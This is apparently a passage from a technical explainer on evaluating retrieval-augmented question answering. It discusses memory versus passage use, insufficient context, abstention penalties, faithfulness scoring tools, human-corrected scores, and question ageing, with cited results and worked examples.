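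An evaluation can also split questions by whether the reader answers them correctly with the passages and without them. In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately score the questions that the model gets right only from memory and those it gets right only with the passages. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ConflictBank, a set built around conflicts between passages and memory. An ordinary reader was right on 69.4% of the questions, and a method that compares the probabilities of the two answers was right on 69.6%. But where only memory was right, the ordinary reader scored 1.7% and the other method 36.4%. Where only the passages led to the right answer, the method scored lower, at 92.3% against the ordinary reader's 100%. The ordinary reader's score there is 100% by definition, because the group includes only questions it answered correctly with the passages. This kind of split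 therefore can't show how often a reader fails with good passages, which the IRB split can.

### Correct answers from insufficient passages

In the Hopeless group, the models still answered 40% to 54% of the questions correctly. Do and colleagues suggest that other documents contained the answer, or that partial evidence helped the models recall or deduce it. Their label indicates only whether the retriever found particular documents, so one has to check the passages the reader received to know whether it had enough evidence to answer.

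*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels a context sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for a question about Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be right, so a tester can apply it without gold answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the passages contain the gold answer matched the human labels on 81%.

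They used this rater on three datasets and graded the answers with a language model. FreshQA has questions whose answers change over time. The table gives the share of correct answers when the context was insufficient. Its last column covers the 52 cases with insufficient context among the 115 that people labelled.

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | Human-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 61.4% | 59.5% | 23.1% |
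| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% | 49.5% | 49.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% | 40.4% | 38.3% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9% | 10.1% | 37.9% | 9.6% |

Joren and colleagues summarise the results for the leading models of the time as 35% to 62%. They believe most of these answers came from memory, but they list other explanations. A guess on a yes/no question has a 50% chance of being right. The passages may supply one step in a chain of reasoning and the model's knowledge the rest. The question may be ambiguous, and the model may pick the intended meaning. The rater may also be wrong. The much lower figures in the last column come from questions chosen to depend on their context. A figure like 50% therefore depends on the dataset as much as on the model.

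Models also often give wrong answers in this situation when they should decline. On the 52 human-labelled cases, the models in the table were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro sets of Wikipedia pages that lacked the answer and told it to report that the answer was missing. The model gave a false answer 54.3% of the time, and adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference.

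This habit can even raise a system's accuracy score. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) uploaded the same 1,000 documents to three commercial products, one document for each of 1,000 questions, and asked every question three times. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to state the answer, so a system that answers only from its documents should decline to answer.

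| Product | Accuracy | Accuracy when it answered | Unsupported questions it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 16.7% |

Gemini answered in 53 of the 54 runs on unsupported questions, and 33 of those answers were right, which helped it to the highest accuracy. A report can correct for this by setting a penalty k for each wrong answer:

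score = share correct − k × share wrong

Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability that the answer is right exceeds k/(k + 1). This threshold is 0.5 for k = 1, which Pham and Tran used, and 0.8 for k = 4. With k = 4 and every answer to an unsupported question counted as wrong, OpenAI's product scored highest, at 0.862, while Gemini scored 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai scored 0.767.

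CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and colleagues. The prompts for the other two products included an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai's prompt did not. This difference puts CustomGPT.ai at a disadvantage, but the refusal rates still don't compare the products on equal terms. The gap between 22.2% and 16.7% comes from only three runs.

### What automatic scoring tools measure

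Many developers rely on scoring tools that automatically compare the answer with the retrieved passages. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the best known. Its faithfulness score is the share of claims in the answer that a language model can infer from the passages. Two other scores measure whether the answer addresses the question and how much of the retrieved text is relevant to it. These scores don't measure correctness because they don't use a gold answer.

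*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) scores similar qualities with small judge models trained on generated examples. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also uses a reference answer, so it can count correct, wrong and missing claims. It labels a correct claim "self-knowledge" if no retrieved passage supports it.

| Source of a correct claim | Faithfulness score | Counts as self-knowledge |
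|---|---|---|
| A passage that supports it | High | No |
| Memory, and a passage also supports it | High | No |
| Memory, and no passage supports it | Low | Yes |

The first two rows have identical scores because these tools compare finished texts. Abbas and colleagues' entailment checks, which detected memory-based claims no better than chance, also compare finished texts.

Ru and colleagues found self-knowledge rates of only 0.8% to 3.4% in eight systems. Memory may have supplied a larger share of the claims, because the rate leaves out any claim that also appears in the retrieved passages. With GPT-4 as the reader, the rate fell from 3.4% to 1.4% when a better retriever replaced BM25. Ru and colleagues take such falls as a sign that readers use better passages. But the rate would also have fallen if GPT-4 had written the same claims from memory, because a better retriever finds more passages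 that agree with them. Their "context utilization" score has the same weakness, because it is the share of correct claims in the passages that also appear in the answer, whether the reader took them from the passages or from memory.

Es and colleagues tested their faithfulness score on pairs of answers, one written with a Wikipedia page and one without. The score matched human annotators' judgments of which answer was more faithful in 95% of cases. However, the 50 pages covered events after the model's training ended, so answers written without a page could seldom match it. The test therefore included almost none of the difficult cases, in which the model's memory agrees with the page.

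Some definitions of faithfulness give misleading scores when a model has no passages. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), systems with retrieval scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness on DeepEval, while a model with no passages scored 0.978. DeepEval penalises claims that contradict the context, and no claim can contradict an empty context.

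Automatic grades are still useful if people check some of them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use about 150 human labels to correct their judges' scores, with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected score = average judge score on all answers + average of (human label − judge score) on the checked sample

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of 2,000 answers. In a separate sample of 150, people reject 11 answers that the judge accepted and accept two that it rejected. The correction is (2 − 11)/150, or −6 percentage points, which gives a corrected score of 84% with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%. The corrected score better measures whether the passages support the answers. It still doesn't measure whether the reader model used the passages, because neither the judge nor people can tell from an answer and a passage where the model got the answer.

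### Two systems with the same F1

Here is an invented score sheet for two systems, X and Y, that use the same retriever. Every test question comes with all its supporting passages.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with all passages | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1 closed-book | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| F1 with the supporting passages removed | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| F1 with distractors removed instead | 0.75 | 0.75 |
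| F1 on facts that changed after training, with current passages | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Answers that the cited passage supports | 90% | 90% |

Most of X's score survives support removal, and most of Y's does not. On a stable encyclopaedic task, the main danger is a failed search. If the retriever misses the support for a share f of the questions, the expected F1 is

(1 − f) × 0.75 + f × F1 without support

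With f = 0.2, this is 0.74 for X and 0.65 for Y, so X is the better choice unless the service promises a source for every answer. When the search fails, X may be right but has no valid source to cite.

When documents change over time, as a company's policies do, the main danger is an outdated answer. If the search always works but a fifth of the questions concern facts that changed after training, X scores 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.68 and Y scores 0.74, so Y is now the better choice. X's errors may also be hard to notice, because an old policy sounds as plausible as the new one.

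Real tasks carry both dangers. Let c be the share of questions about changed facts, and assume that the search never fails on those. Then

F1 of X − F1 of Y = 0.41f − 0.30c

so X is better only if f is more than about 0.73 times c. If the search fails on a tenth of the questions and a fifth concern changed facts, Y leads by about 0.02.

X is unsuitable for the changing collection because it scores too low on changed facts when given the current passages. Its high score after support removal isn't a fault in itself, since a system that scored 0.68 without support and 0.70 on changed facts would suit both tasks.

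### Incomplete gold answers

As described earlier, Shao and Huang found 80% of a sample of 25 "wrong" answers acceptable. On AmbigQA's development set, their system gave 2,046 answers that counted as right and 1,323 that counted as wrong, so 61% of its output appeared correct. If 80% of the "wrong" answers were acceptable, the true figure would be about 92%. A sample of 25 is small, and its 95% confidence interval of 61% to 91% puts the true figure anywhere from 85% to 96%. Even the low end is far above 61%. (Some of the acceptable answers may only reword others that the system had already given, which would lower these figures.)

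Such errors matter more when they affect some conditions more than others, as they sometimes do. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on MuSiQue differed by 26.5 points between sufficient and insufficient contexts when they searched the output for the gold answer, and by 33.9 points when a language model graded the same output. String matching can also give credit to replies that don't answer the question. One reply to a question about Amazon's most watched premiere described a plot about "the forging of the Rings of Power", which contains the gold answer, the title of the series.

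A sample for human checking should include answers from every condition, both those marked right and those marked wrong. The checkers shouldn't know which condition an answer came from.

### Prompts, small samples and hidden probabilities

A closed-book prompt can measure a model's willingness to guess instead of its memory. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question when it had no passages, so its closed-book accuracy was zero. Yet it correctly answered 41.2% of the questions whose passages were insufficient, so it probably already knew some of the answers. Each condition should use the same instructions about guessing and declining, and the report should include the full prompts.

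Percentages for groups of results should be reported with the number of cases in each group, because some groups can be very small. In the IRB results for false-premise questions, GPT-4.1 scored 100% in the Resilience group and 0% in the Redundant group. But it had recognised only 1% of the 200 false premises closed-book, so both percentages are based on about two questions.

Memory-based answers are often rare, so a test can easily produce none. If none appear in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on their true rate is about 3/n, or 6% for 50 cases. Repeated runs of the same question are not independent, so 54 runs on 18 questions provide less information than 54 different questions would.

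Many commercial models don't reveal the token probabilities needed for the log ratio, but support removal and counterfactual substitution still work. To roughly estimate confidence, Joren and colleagues ask such models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. Using the same prompt closed-book could estimate the answer prior with little compute, but testers would first have to check that the stated probabilities are calibrated. Sampling, as in the matched-pair test, doesn't rely on the model's own estimate but takes more compute.

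### Questions that age

A test of evidence use becomes less informative as new models learn its answers. Agents score lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp, possibly in part for this reason. In the IRB results, GPT-5 answered 48.4% of questions from 2024 correctly closed-book but only 30.4% of those from 2025. With retrieved documents, it scored 81.4% on the 2024 questions and 83.5% on the 2025 questions, so these scores alone would not show the closed-book difference.

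Those figures could reflect ageing, since GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, or the questions from 2025 may be harder to guess. Llama-3.3-70B's score also fell, from 16.7% to 10.1%, although its training data ended in December 2023 and covered neither year. That drop of about two fifths is as large in proportion as GPT-5's. Running successive models on the same questions would separate the two explanations.

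A closed-book score from an older model is no substitute for testing the current one, and a report should give the date of the questions and the model's training cutoff. Replacing old questions needn't be expensive. Do and colleagues generated 1,838 questions in 16 hours for about $18, and people found no faults in 94.5% of the 200 they checked.
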